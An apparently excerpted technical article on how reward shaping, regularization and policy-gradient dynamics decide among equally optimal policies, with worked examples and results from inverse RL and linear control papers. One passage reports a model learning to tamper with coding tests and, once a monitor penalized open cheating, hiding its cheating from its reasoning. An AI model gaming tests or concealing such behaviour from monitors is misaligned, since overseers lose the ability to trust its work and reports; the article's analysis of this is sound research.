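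Shaping a Q-learner's reward is therefore another way of setting its starting values, which are part of its inductive bias. When several actions are equally good, these values can determine which one it settles on. Suppose a learner in the six-state problem starts with every estimate at 0.1, uses α = 0.5, always takes the highest-rated action and breaks ties at random. Without shaping, trying any action in S for the first time lowers that action's estimate to 0.095, so the learner tries all three. By then it has found the reward beyond A and B, and whether it settles on "up" or "down" is random.

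Now let Φ(A) = 1, with all other potentials zero. The first try of "up" raises its estimate to 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.09 − 0.1) = 0.545, while a first try of "down" or "side" still lowers its estimate to 0.095. The learner goes up by the third episode at the latest and keeps doing so, whatever the random seed. If Φ(B) = 1 instead, it always settles on "down". Both rewards have the same 16 optimal policies, but the learner stops visiting B under the first and A under the second.

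Shaping doesn't change the policy that training reaches with an exact policy gradient. For a tabular softmax policy, the update for each action is proportional to Q(s,a) − V(s). Shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s), so the update stays the same. Shaping can still affect training when these values have to be estimated from experience.

Even an ideal potential can work badly if the learner's Q-value estimates start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid that an agent had to cross from corner to opposite corner. They used the true optimal values V\* as the potential, which makes the shaped reward zero for every optimal action and negative for all others. Q-learning converged quickly when all estimates started at zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. A learner that starts too high has to try every action in a state before it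 can identify the best one. One that starts too low may keep repeating a poor action, because even a slightly negative reward is better than its initial estimate.

Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, although the optimal policies stay the same. Setting a neural network's starting estimates directly is also difficult, so they instead add a constant to the potential of every nonterminal state. This shifts the reward for each ordinary step by a fixed amount, but the constant is subtracted from the reward when the episode ends, which can lead the agent to seek any ending or avoid all of them.

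### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that demonstrations from an optimal agent cannot in general distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. An agent rewarded only for reaching G and one that also received and repaid the bonus for C would have the same reasons to act in every state. If a trained program did have a goal of its own, its behavior in this environment could not reveal which of the two it was.

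Skalse and colleagues list other changes to the reward that behavior can fail to reveal. One, which they call *S′-redistribution*, applies when an action can lead to several next states. The rewards for those outcomes can change as long as their average, weighted by the transition probabilities, stays the same. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this leaves each policy's expected return unchanged, while shaping shifts all of them by the same constant.

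When the transitions and discount factor are fixed and every state is reachable, two rewards give the same ranking of all policies if and only if some combination of shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*).

An observer who sees only optimal behavior cannot infer the full ranking of policies. If an agent sometimes goes up and sometimes down but never visits C or D, the rewards in those two states can vary greatly. Skalse and colleagues make the limit explicit: leaving the visited states must not become attractive. The reward for entering G from D could be 1.1 instead of 1, because the route through C would then return 0.81 × 1.1 = 0.891, still less than 0.9. It could even be 100 if stepping from S into C carried a penalty of more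 than 80.1.

The six-state problem shows how much each change preserves.

| Reward | Optimal from the start | Within 0.1 of the best | Optimal in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| Shaping with Φ(C) = 1 | same 16 | same 20 | same 2 |
| All rewards doubled | same 16 | 16 | same 2 |
| Charge of 5 for stepping from S into C | same 16 | 16 | same 2 |
| Entering G from D pays −1 | same 16 | 16 | 4 others |
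| Bonus of 0.9 for stepping from S into C, never repaid | 4 others | 4 | 1 other |

If the reward for entering G from D is −1, an agent that is optimal in every state would wait in D forever, whereas under the original reward it would leave. Someone would have to place the agent in D to detect this difference, because under both rewards an agent that starts from S goes up or down and away from D.

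### When the transition probabilities change

S′-redistribution is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.6, and a risky action, which leads to state X or state Y. From either state, the next step ends the episode. The risky action is equally likely to lead to X or Y in training, but leads to X nine times out of ten in deployment. The discount factor is still 0.9.

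| Reward | Total if the agent reaches X | Total if it reaches Y | Risky action in training | Risky action in deployment | Best action in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | risky |
| Redistributed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | safe |
| Shaped, with Φ(X) = 2 | 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | risky |

All three rewards make the safe action best in training, by 0.6 to 0.5. In deployment, opposite actions are optimal under the original and redistributed rewards. The shaped reward still has the same optimal action as the original, because its bonuses cancel along each path separately, however likely that path is.

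Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Wherever an action's transition probabilities change, some redistributed reward matches the original in training and gives that action any chosen expected reward in deployment. A reward of 124.875 for reaching X and −123.875 for reaching Y still averages 0.5 in training but 100 in deployment. If the probability of X rose only from 0.50 to 0.51, the same average of 100 would require rewards of nearly 5,000 in size. The theorem shows that such rewards exist, but not how likely a learning method is to end up with one, which depends on the method's inductive bias. The theorem also requires a reward that depends on the next state, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't be redistributed across next states.

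Shaping is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies if the bonus is stored with the action and the transitions later change. Fu and colleagues consider a reward that calculates each action's bonus from where the action led in training, then keeps that bonus fixed. With Φ(C) = 1 in the six-state problem, "side" in S would always earn 0.9. If "side" later led to A, the agent would collect 0.9 for taking it and another 0.9 for going on to G, without passing through C, where the bonus would be canceled. "Side" would then have a value of 1.8 under the stored reward, although all three actions in S would tie at 0.9 under the original reward.

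To avoid this, Fu and colleagues built a learning method that splits the inferred reward into a part that depends only on the current state and a part that has the form of a shaping term. In their experiments, they transferred only the first part to environments with different dynamics. It still produced optimal or near-optimal behavior, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

Bonuses computed for one discount factor can also fail to cancel under another. In the six-state problem, suppose an agent discounts by 0.5 but receives the bonuses computed for 0.9. The route through C then earns 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65, which is more than the 0.5 for going straight to the goal. Without the bonuses, the route through C would earn only 0.25. Relatedly, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a method that cannot detect shaping at one discount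 factor may infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies if the observed agent used another.

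## Tied actions: which of two equally rewarded answers training picks

Shaping rewards can determine which of two tied actions a Q-learner ends up choosing, but they don't change an exact policy gradient. Something else must determine which action a policy gradient favors, and a problem with one question and three possible answers is small enough to work out what.

Answer 1 is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while answers 2 and 3 are correct and earn 1. Before training, the policy gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every policy that never gives answer 1 is optimal, however it divides its probability between the other two.

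### Two gradients, two optimal policies

Suppose the policy is a softmax table with entries θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and let V be the expected reward, here the chance of a correct answer. The natural policy gradient changes each entry at a rate of r − V, where r is the reward for that answer. Answers 2 and 3 earn the same reward, so their entries rise by the same amount and answer 2 stays three times as likely as answer 3. As the probability of answer 1 falls to zero, the policy approaches (0, 0.75, 0.25), which is the starting policy restricted to the correct answers.

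The plain policy gradient multiplies each rate by the answer's probability π, giving π × (r − V). Answer 2 starts three times as likely as answer 3, so its entry rises three times as fast. This increases its lead and speeds it up further. The policy ends up at (0, 1, 0).

The claim about the plain gradient rests on a derivation for exact gradients and very small steps, not on an experiment. For a correct answer, r − V equals π₁, the probability of answer 1. Write Z for the sum of e^θ over the three answers, so that π₂ = e^(θ₂)/Z and π₃ = e^(θ₃)/Z. Then

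rate of θ₂ = e^(θ₂) × π₁/Z

rate of θ₃ = e^(θ₃) × π₁/Z

It follows that e^(−θ₂) and e^(−θ₃) both fall at the rate π₁/Z, so the difference e^(−θ₃) − e^(−θ₂) never changes.

Adding the same number to all three entries does not change the policy, so we can set their starting values to the logarithms of the probabilities. Then e^(−θ₂) is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, e^(−θ₃) is 1/0.1 = 10, and the difference is 6.67. We can check the rule at the first instant of training, when θ₂ rises at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and θ₃ at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. At that instant e^(−θ₂) falls at (1/0.3) × 0.18 = 0.6 and e^(−θ₃) falls at 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, so their difference does not change.

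Since e^(−θ₂) is always positive, e^(−θ₃) stays above 6.67, so e^(θ₃) can rise from 0.1 to no more than 0.15. The three rates add up to zero, so θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ is constant. θ₁ falls without limit, because if it leveled off, the other two would too, and answer 1 would keep a positive probability, which would push θ₁ down further. The sum θ₂ + θ₃ therefore grows without limit, and because θ₃ is bounded above, θ₂ must grow without limit.

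In the table, time is the total of the step sizes, so a hundred steps of size 0.01 make one unit.

| Chance of a correct answer | Natural gradient: time | Natural gradient: answers 2 and 3 | Plain gradient: time | Plain gradient: answers 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 and 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.675 and 0.225 | 8.6 | 0.80 and 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.74 and 0.25 | 59 | 0.95 and 0.04 |
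| 0.999 | 7.3 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 520 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| 1 (limit) | | 0.75 and 0.25 | | 1 and 0 |

The plain gradient takes a very long time to finish. Late in training, the probability of answer 1 falls in proportion to 1/t, but the probability of answer 3 falls only in proportion to 1/√t. Answer 3 takes about 94,000 units of time to reach a probability of 0.001. If training stopped at 99 percent correct, answer 3 would still appear in one reply out of 25.

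To predict the limit under the natural gradient, one needs the ratio of the correct answers' starting probabilities. Under the plain gradient, one only needs to know which correct answer starts out more probable, however slightly. If the two start exactly equal, they stay equal. Practical training estimates the gradient from sampled answers, so when the correct answers start with similar probabilities, the random seed may determine which one becomes more probable.

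### The optimal policy closest to the start

What the natural gradient does with three answers is a special case of a theorem. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting policy. They measure closeness with the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q is

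KL(p, q) = Σ over a of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a))

For problems with many states, they compute this in each state and average the results, weighting each state by how often the optimal policy visits it. They call the average the *Kakade divergence*.

With a single question, there is only one state to average over. The divergence from the starting policy is 0.92 for the policy (0, 0.75, 0.25), 1.06 for an even split between the correct answers, 1.20 for always giving answer 2, and 2.30 for always giving answer 3. The natural gradient leads to the first of these, and no other optimal policy is closer to the starting policy.

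The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact gradients and continuous time. The starting policy must give every action some probability, and any such policy must have some chance of visiting every state.

With several states, the closest optimal policy may split a tie differently than the starting probabilities in that state suggest. In the six-state problem, "up" and "down" tie in S. Suppose the starting policy takes each of them with probability 1/3, but goes with probability 0.5 from A and only 0.25 from B. To be optimal on both routes, the policy has to change more in B than in A. Under the natural gradient, "up" becomes 2^0.9 = 1.87 times as likely as "down", or 65 percent to 35. The exponent is the discount factor, because A and B come one step after S.

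Müller and Cayci also show what happens if training stops early. At time t, the natural gradient has reached exactly the policy that maximizes

expected reward − (1/t) × divergence from the starting policy

(They scale the reward by 1 − γ, which makes no difference for a single question.) Stopping at t = 5 is therefore the same as training to completion with a penalty of strength 0.2 for moving away from the start. Both give answer 2 with probability 0.74, answer 3 with probability 0.25, and answer 1 with probability 0.01.

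### A bias toward high entropy

*Entropy*, −Σ p(a) × log p(a), measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer and highest for one that gives all answers equally often. If the natural gradient starts from the uniform policy in a problem with one state, the optimal policy closest to that start is the one with the highest entropy. This policy splits its probability evenly among the best actions.

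Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, found a related bias in an algorithm that learns from experience. An actor-critic method combines an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates the action values. Their version starts with the uniform policy and learns from a single unbroken run through the environment. It has no entropy bonus and no exploration beyond sampling actions from the policy.

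They prove that, with high probability, every policy along the way satisfies

KL divergence ≤ log k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions. The divergence runs from the highest-entropy optimal policy to the current one, averaged over the states that the former visits. The bound does not grow with training time. (Müller and Cayci describe it as growing with the number of iterations, but k counts actions.) Hu and colleagues use the bound to show that the algorithm explores enough to reach a nearly optimal policy without any added exploration.

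The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite and that the expected reward and the expected next state are linear functions of the features that encode states and actions. It also assumes that at least one optimal policy can get from any state to any other.

This result is weaker than convergence. With three actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 101, so a policy with two tied actions in every state could satisfy it while taking one of them with a probability of around 10^−88. The bound does rule out a tied action's probability going to zero, which is what happens to answer 3 under the plain gradient.

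The natural gradient also doesn't always end at the policy on which the bound is centered. That policy is the highest-entropy optimal policy, which Hu and colleagues define as the one that splits ties evenly in each state, so in S it takes "up" half the time and "down" half the time. If B offered three ways of waiting instead of one, a uniform starting policy would go from B with probability 0.25, and the natural gradient would end at the 65 to 35 split.

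### A small bonus can decide everything

So far the reward has stayed fixed. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how a slight change in the reward affects the optimal policy.

The best achievable values change smoothly as the reward changes. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal action value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). The best action also changes smoothly if every state has only one best action under the original reward and all rewards close to it. If the set of actions is also finite, the best action doesn't change at all when the change in reward is small enough.

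The optimal policy can change abruptly when actions are tied. Xu proves that for any two tied actions and any ε above zero, some change in reward of at most ε makes one action strictly better than the other. The proof slightly raises the value of the chosen action, then works backward through the Bellman equation to find a reward that produces the new values. If the policy had split its probability evenly among m tied actions, the change moves (m − 1)/m of the total probability to the chosen action.

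If answer 3 earns 1.001 instead of 1, the highest possible reward rises by only 0.001, but the optimal policy becomes unique and always gives answer 3. Before the change, that policy was one of infinitely many optimal ones, and training with either gradient did not lead to it.

The tiny bonus makes the optimal policy jump, but training may take so long to reach that policy that a run of ordinary length can end as if there were no bonus. Under the natural gradient, the bonus multiplies the ratio of answer 3's probability to answer 2's by e^(0.001t). When the policy reaches 99 percent correct, at about t = 5, the bonus has changed this ratio by only half a percent. Answer 3 overtakes answer 2 after about 1,100 units of time. Under the plain gradient, answer 3 first becomes so rare that the bonus has almost no effect, and by a rough calculation it needs more than half a million units to catch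 up.

A larger bonus can have an effect within a practical training run. Xu describes a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token (a word or piece of a word) by which its reasoning misses a requested length. A miss of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03, far less than a wrong answer does. The trained models learned to control the length of their reasoning, and at a given length they solved more mathematics problems than a baseline that cut the reasoning off.

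### Removing the jump

*Entropy regularization* adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy to the reward in every state. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is an action value that includes future entropy bonuses. This policy is unique, and it gives tied actions equal probabilities and nearly tied actions nearly equal ones.

Xu proves that the policy now changes continuously with the reward. If no reward changes by more than δ, the probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

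δ / (2α(1 − γ))

With α = 0.2, the policy gives answers 2 and 3 with probability 0.498 each. The bonus of 0.001 for answer 3 changes these probabilities to 0.497 and 0.500. This shift of 0.00125 is within the bound of 0.0025.

The drawback is that the policy still gives the wrong answer sometimes, 0.3 percent of the time with α = 0.2 and 16 percent with α = 1. A smaller α reduces these errors, but it also makes the probabilities change more steeply with the bonus, though they no longer jump. At α = 0.0001, the same bonus is enough to move nearly all the probability to answer 3.

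A penalty for moving away from the starting policy also gives a unique best policy, but a different one. Each starting probability is multiplied by e^(Q/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Answer 2 remains three times as likely as answer 3, as it was under the starting policy. Xu points out that language-model training often includes such a penalty, which can break ties in favor of the starting model's habits. Experiments would have to show how closely fine-tuned models stay to their starting model in practice.

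The penalty reduces the reward by at most τ times the divergence of the closest optimal policy, here 0.92τ. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, apart from slower-changing factors. With three answers, the loss is 0.01 at τ = 0.2 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.1, while the 0.92τ bound gives 0.18 and 0.09. A weak penalty can therefore settle a tie with almost no loss of reward.

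| What settles the tie | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, run to its limit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient, run to its limit | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus, as α approaches zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty for leaving the start, as τ approaches zero | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Bonus of 0.001 for answer 3, at the optimum | 0 | 1 |

Without the last row's bonus, all of these policies earn a reward of 1.

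### From the theorems to language models

Xu uses the theorems to interpret several failures of language models. In one, OpenAI trained its o3-mini model on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the code passed its tests. The model learned to tamper with the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80 percent. In a follow-up experiment, OpenAI also penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. The model became more honest, but when it did cheat, its reasoning rarely revealed it. On Xu's reading, the penalty made the policy jump from open to hidden cheating.

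The theorems do not establish this interpretation. They concern arbitrarily small changes in reward at an exact tie, and Xu acknowledges that the size of the change in this experiment is unknown. The result can also be explained without a tie. If a model can't solve a task honestly, tampering with the tests earns more reward than failing honestly, and once open cheating carries a penalty, hidden cheating earns more than open cheating.

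Xu also trained a 72-billion-parameter model with three reward models, for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly changing the safety reward model led to large differences on safety and values tests, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. But each comparison is between one trained model and another, so repeated runs with different seeds would be needed to tell how much of the difference came from the change and how much from chance. Xu's theory leaves out the training process, though he suggests that its random noise may move a policy among tied options and cause such differences between runs.

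Xu treats long and short correct answers as equally good when the reward depends only on correctness. But his theorems assume a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward at the end of a shorter answer is worth more. Correct answers of different lengths tie exactly only if γ = 1.

### Are ties too rare to matter?

One could object that exact ties hardly ever happen. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves a lemma that if the reward for each state comes from a continuous distribution, then with probability one there is only one optimal visit distribution (list of visit weights) from any starting state. Two different courses would tie only if their total rewards were exactly equal, which is as unlikely as drawing the same real number twice.

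The lemma does not make the optimal policy unique. As Turner notes elsewhere in the thread, choices in unreachable states do not affect the visit distribution. In the six-state problem, a small random adjustment to the rewards would almost certainly break the tie between "up" and "down", but eight policies would still be optimal from the start, as with the reward of 1.01 for entering G from A.

The lemma also doesn't cover rewards that come from a short list of values. If a grader gives each of three answers either 0 or 1, there are eight possible reward functions, and five of them leave at least two answers tied for best. Ties are also routine when language models are trained with a binary grader because, as Xu points out, many different texts can end in the correct answer and they all get the same score.

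Continuous rewards still produce near ties. If 100 answers receive independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best two have a 63 percent chance of being within 0.01 of each other. At a gap of 0.01, the natural gradient needs about 100 units of time to change their ratio by a factor of e, but only a few units to get rid of answers that score much worse. In a run much shorter than 100 units, the starting policy largely determines which of the two is more common, much as it would at an exact tie.

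### Questions that training never asks

Neither kind of regularization determines behavior on inputs that never occur in training. Suppose a second question never appears in training. The expected reward, the entropy bonus and the penalty are all averages over the training questions, so the second question has zero weight in each. Every way of answering it is therefore equally good under the objective, whatever the values of α and τ.

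If the question appears very rarely in training, the best policy is unique again, but answering that question differently barely lowers the objective. If the question makes up one in a million of those asked, a penalty of strength 0.2 subtracts only 0.0000002 from the objective when the answer distribution is one unit of KL divergence away from the starting policy.

The uniqueness results rely on assumptions that rule out this problem. Müller and Cayci require every state to have some chance of being visited. Xu notes that his analysis implicitly assumes access to all states, whereas in practice only the states a policy encounters in training shape its behavior. Because the second question is an unvisited state, a tabular policy would keep its initial answers to it. A neural network's answers could change through shared parameters without affecting the penalty.

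## A linear controller trained from a few starting states

A linear controller lies between a tabular policy and a neural network. It uses the same parameters in every state, but it is simple enough that we can calculate how training from a few starting states affects its behavior from the others.

In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) did this calculation for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. Many controllers can be optimal from the training states, and which one policy gradient reaches depends on the states the system visits while the controller still performs poorly.

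### The regulator

A state x is a list of D numbers, such as positions and velocities. At each step the controller chooses another list of numbers, the control u, and the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu

The fixed matrix A describes how the system moves if left alone, and the fixed matrix B describes how the controls affect it. The controller is a matrix K that sets u = Kx, so the next state is (A + BK)x.

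The aim is to bring the state to zero and keep it there. The usual cost of an episode of H steps adds up xᵀQx + uᵀRu over the steps, where Q sets the price of being away from zero and R the price of using the controls. Razin and colleagues mostly study the case in which controls are free and the cost is simply the sum of squared distances from zero:

cost = |x₀|² + |x₁|² + … + |x_H|²

A low cost corresponds to a high undiscounted return. They also assume that B is invertible, so the controller can push the state in any direction.

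No controller can change the first term, so the lowest possible cost is |x₀|². A controller achieves this only if it sends the state to zero in one step, which requires Kx₀ = −B⁻¹Ax₀. The controller K = −B⁻¹A does this from every starting state.

### Infinitely many optimal controllers

Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and every training episode starts at e₁ = (1, 0). Optimality from e₁ determines Ke₁, the first column of K. The second column, Ke₂, gives the control at e₂ = (0, 1) and can be any two numbers, so there are infinitely many optimal controllers.

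The same happens in D dimensions whenever some states are not weighted sums of the training states. All optimal controllers then agree on the training states and their weighted sums, but can differ arbitrarily in directions at right angles to all of them.

The differences can be large. Let A and B both be the identity matrix I, so that a state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. Every controller with Ke₁ = −e₁ is optimal from e₁. If Ke₂ = −e₂, a state starting at e₂ goes straight to zero. If Ke₂ = 0, it never moves. If Ke₂ = e₂, its distance from zero doubles at every step and reaches 256 after eight steps. All three controllers have a training cost of 1.

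Razin and colleagues measure how well a controller handles the untrained directions by placing the system one unit from zero along each of them and averaging the squared distance that remains after one step. They divide this error by that of a baseline controller, which is optimal from the training states but applies no control in the untrained directions. A ratio of 0 means perfect control from unseen starting states, and a ratio of 1 means that training did not improve control from those states. A second measure compares the costs of whole episodes in the same way.

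### What an update can change

Training starts from K = 0 and follows the exact gradient of the cost. Each state x in an episode contributes a term vxᵀ to the update, where the vector v depends on how the control at x affects later costs. This term gives zero when applied to any state perpendicular to x. An update therefore doesn't change the control at any state perpendicular to all the states in the episode.

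The first part of Razin and colleagues' Proposition 1 follows directly. At every point in training, Kx = 0 for any x at right angles to all the states visited so far, including those visited in the earliest episodes under poor controllers. An optimal controller takes a training state straight to zero without visiting any others, so training can affect other directions only through episodes from before the controller became optimal.

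The second part gives a system in which training on those episodes does not change the controller's response in other directions. If A = B = I and training starts at e₁, the state never leaves the first axis. The controller learns to stop the state there, but Ke₂ stays at zero. From e₂, the state therefore remains at a distance of 1 from the origin for all H steps, and the cost exceeds the minimum by H. The error ratio is 1 however long training continues, and the proposition extends this to any number of dimensions and any training states that do not span the space. If Ke₂ had started at −0.3e₂, it would also have kept that value, much as a table keeps its starting entries for an unvisited state.

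### A system that swaps two axes

Now let A swap the axes, sending e₁ to e₂ and e₂ to e₁, and keep B = I. Without control, a state that starts at e₁ alternates between e₁ and e₂. Let f₁ be the fraction of the move from e₁ to e₂ that the controller cancels, and f₂ the fraction of the move from e₂ to e₁ that it cancels. The other two entries of K have zero gradient, so they stay at zero.

With two steps per episode, the state goes from e₁ to (1 − f₁)e₂ and then to (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)e₁. The cost is

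1 + (1 − f₁)² + (1 − f₁)²(1 − f₂)²

Both fractions start at zero. Raising f₁ lowers the cost at a rate of 4, because it shrinks both of the last two terms. Raising f₂ lowers it at a rate of 2, because it shrinks only the last. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1/4 therefore gives f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, or

Ke₁ = −e₂ and Ke₂ = −0.5e₁

The cost is now 1, the lowest possible. Training stops here because the state no longer reaches e₂, so changing f₂ doesn't affect the cost. The controller learned about e₂ from a single episode, in which it applied no control. From e₂, it now cancels half of the next move, leaving a squared distance of 0.25 after one step. The baseline leaves 1, so the error ratio is 0.25.

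The controller learns more from longer episodes. In an eight-step episode, the uncontrolled system passes through e₂ four times with at least one step remaining. One update with a learning rate of 1/40 gives f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.8, and the error ratio falls to 0.2² = 0.04. Razin and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that the ratio approaches zero as episodes get longer, for a system that cycles through any number of axes.

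In such a cycle, training helps less on the axes that the state reaches later, because a control applied later in the episode affects fewer costs and so gets a smaller update. With five axes and five steps, the formula gives a controller that cancels the whole move from the first axis, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the moves from the other four.

People usually choose a learning rate for speed and stability, but it also affects what the controller does from e₂. With smaller steps, f₁ rises gradually, and the state gets less and less far along the second axis while f₂ is still rising. In the two-step example, a learning rate of 0.1 leads to an error ratio of about 0.49. In the limit of very small steps, the ratio w satisfies w = −log w, so it is about 0.57. All of these controllers are equally good from e₁.

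A cost that ignores part of the state can even produce a better controller. Suppose the cost counts only the distance along the first axis. With two steps, it is

1 + (1 − f₁)²(1 − f₂)²

Completely canceling either move minimizes this cost, so more controllers are optimal than before. But the two fractions now have equal gradients, so they rise together, and a learning rate of 1/2 takes both to 1 in one step. The resulting controller is optimal from every starting state. Razin and colleagues prove the same for longer cycles if the cost counts only the first axis and the episode length is a multiple of the number of axes.

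### Why it is not the smallest controller

Results from supervised learning suggest a different outcome. In linear regression with too few examples to determine a unique solution, gradient descent with parameters starting at zero reaches the solution with the smallest *Euclidean norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared parameters. Every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the solution is too, and only one solution that fits the data has this form.

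A supervised learner trained only on the example that the correct control at e₁ is −e₂ would therefore end with Ke₂ = 0. This is the baseline controller, which Razin and colleagues prove is always the unique smallest controller among those optimal from the training states. Policy gradient ends with a larger controller in the swapping system.

| Controller for the swapping system | Fraction canceled from e₂ | Error ratio | Squared norm |
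|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest optimal controller (baseline) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 steps per episode, very small learning rate | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| 2 steps per episode, learning rate 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| 2 steps per episode, learning rate 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 steps per episode, learning rate 1/40 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.64 |
| Optimal from every state | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The argument from regression fails because the controller's inputs include every state the system passes through, not just the training states, and these depend on the controller itself. In the swapping system, updates can use e₂ as well as e₁, so the form of the updates no longer determines a single solution. In the system with A = B = I, the state stays in the span of the training states, and the prediction from regression holds.

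Razin and colleagues do not rule out that policy gradient minimizes some other measure of complexity. But any such measure would have to depend on the learning rate and episode length, since the table shows that both change the result.

### When controls have a price

Penalizing control can remove the freedom entirely. In the swapping system with R = I and episodes of unlimited length, the penalty makes it suboptimal to stop the state in one step, so the optimal controller cancels only 62 percent of each move. A state that starts at e₁ goes to 0.38e₂, then to 0.15e₁, and so on, so it keeps visiting both axes. Each of these states has only one optimal control, so there is only one optimal controller.

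If A = I, the same penalty on controls leaves the control at e₂ free, because the optimal path shrinks toward zero along the first axis. Such a penalty determines behavior from e₂ only in systems where it makes the optimal path move in the e₂ direction.

Razin and colleagues have no proof for episodes of limited length, but they trained controllers on a version of the swapping problem from different random starting parameters. The resulting controllers were all within 0.000027 of each other.

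### Random systems

The identity and the swap are extreme cases, so to study more typical ones, Razin and colleagues drew each entry of A independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. Without control, the first D states of such a system almost surely span the whole space, so the controller can in principle learn something about every direction during training.

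Their Theorem 1 says that it does. After one gradient step from a single training state of length 1, with learning rate η and H greater than 1, the expected error is at most

1 − ηH(H − 1)/D

times the expected error of the baseline. The learning rate has to be so small, however, that the guarantee is almost empty. With D = H = 5, the largest reduction it can promise is about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. A second version of the theorem holds with high probability instead of on average, but even for two-step episodes and a 10 percent chance of failure, it needs more than 12,600 dimensions.

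The theorem also covers only the first update, in systems with normally distributed entries, and only the distance after one step, not the cost of an episode. It shows that the effect exists in random systems but gives little information about its size.

Razin and colleagues trained controllers for five-dimensional systems with five-step episodes, using 20 random seeds and 100,000 updates per run. The median training cost came within 0.00000001 of the minimum for each type of system. From unseen starting states, controllers for the identity system did no better than the baseline, while those for cyclic and random systems did much better, though not perfectly.

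Extending the episodes from five steps to eight improved the results, as the theory for cyclic systems suggests, but much longer episodes made training unstable. It remains unexplained why random systems often led to worse control from unseen states than the cycle did, and why drawing B and Q at random as well as A made the results significantly better.

### A pendulum and a quadcopter

Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two nonlinear systems in simulation. An untrained network usually produces controls close to zero, so at first both systems fall through positions lower than their starting positions in training. The researchers tested whether the trained networks could control the systems from lower starting positions.

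In the pendulum task, the controller applies a torque to bring the pendulum upright, at an angle of 3.14 radians, and hold it there for the rest of a 100-step episode. Training used two starting angles, 0.5 radians to either side of upright. The test used five angles much farther from upright, including hanging straight down. From all five, the pendulum finished within 0.04 radians of upright.

The training objective did not require this. Razin and colleagues trained a second network with an added term that rewarded it for leaving the pendulum hanging down when it started from the five unseen angles. The network learned to do so and still brought the pendulum upright from the two training angles.

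The quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, has to reach and hold a height of 1 meter. Its state consists of 12 numbers, and an episode lasts one second. Training used seven starting positions at heights from 0.75 to 1.25 meters, and the first test used five at 0.5 meters. A second experiment kept the same seven training positions and added unseen starts at 0.25 meters. The table shows where each experiment's controller took the quadcopter from the five test positions they shared.

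| Unseen start at 0.5 meters | Final height, first experiment | Final height, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Directly below the target | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 meters to one side along x | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 meters to the other side along x | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 meters to one side along y | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 meters to the other side along y | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Both controllers reached 1.00 meters from all seven training positions. Razin and colleagues describe the first experiment as near-perfect, based on a cost measure that compares the controller with a network trained to go to the ground from the five unseen starts. That network ended at a height of about zero from all five, so the comparison favors the controller. The individual results are more mixed. From one unseen start, the first controller ended at half the target height, falling at more than 3 meters per second.

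The two controllers also failed from different sides of the target. The training positions are symmetrical around the target, so the cost did not favor handling one side better than the other. The difference most likely comes from the random initial weights, although two controllers are too few to tell how much behavior usually varies between runs.

Performance got worse farther from the training positions. From the five starts at 0.25 meters, the second controller ended at heights between 0.70 and 1.14 meters but was still falling at 1.4 to 3.1 meters per second.

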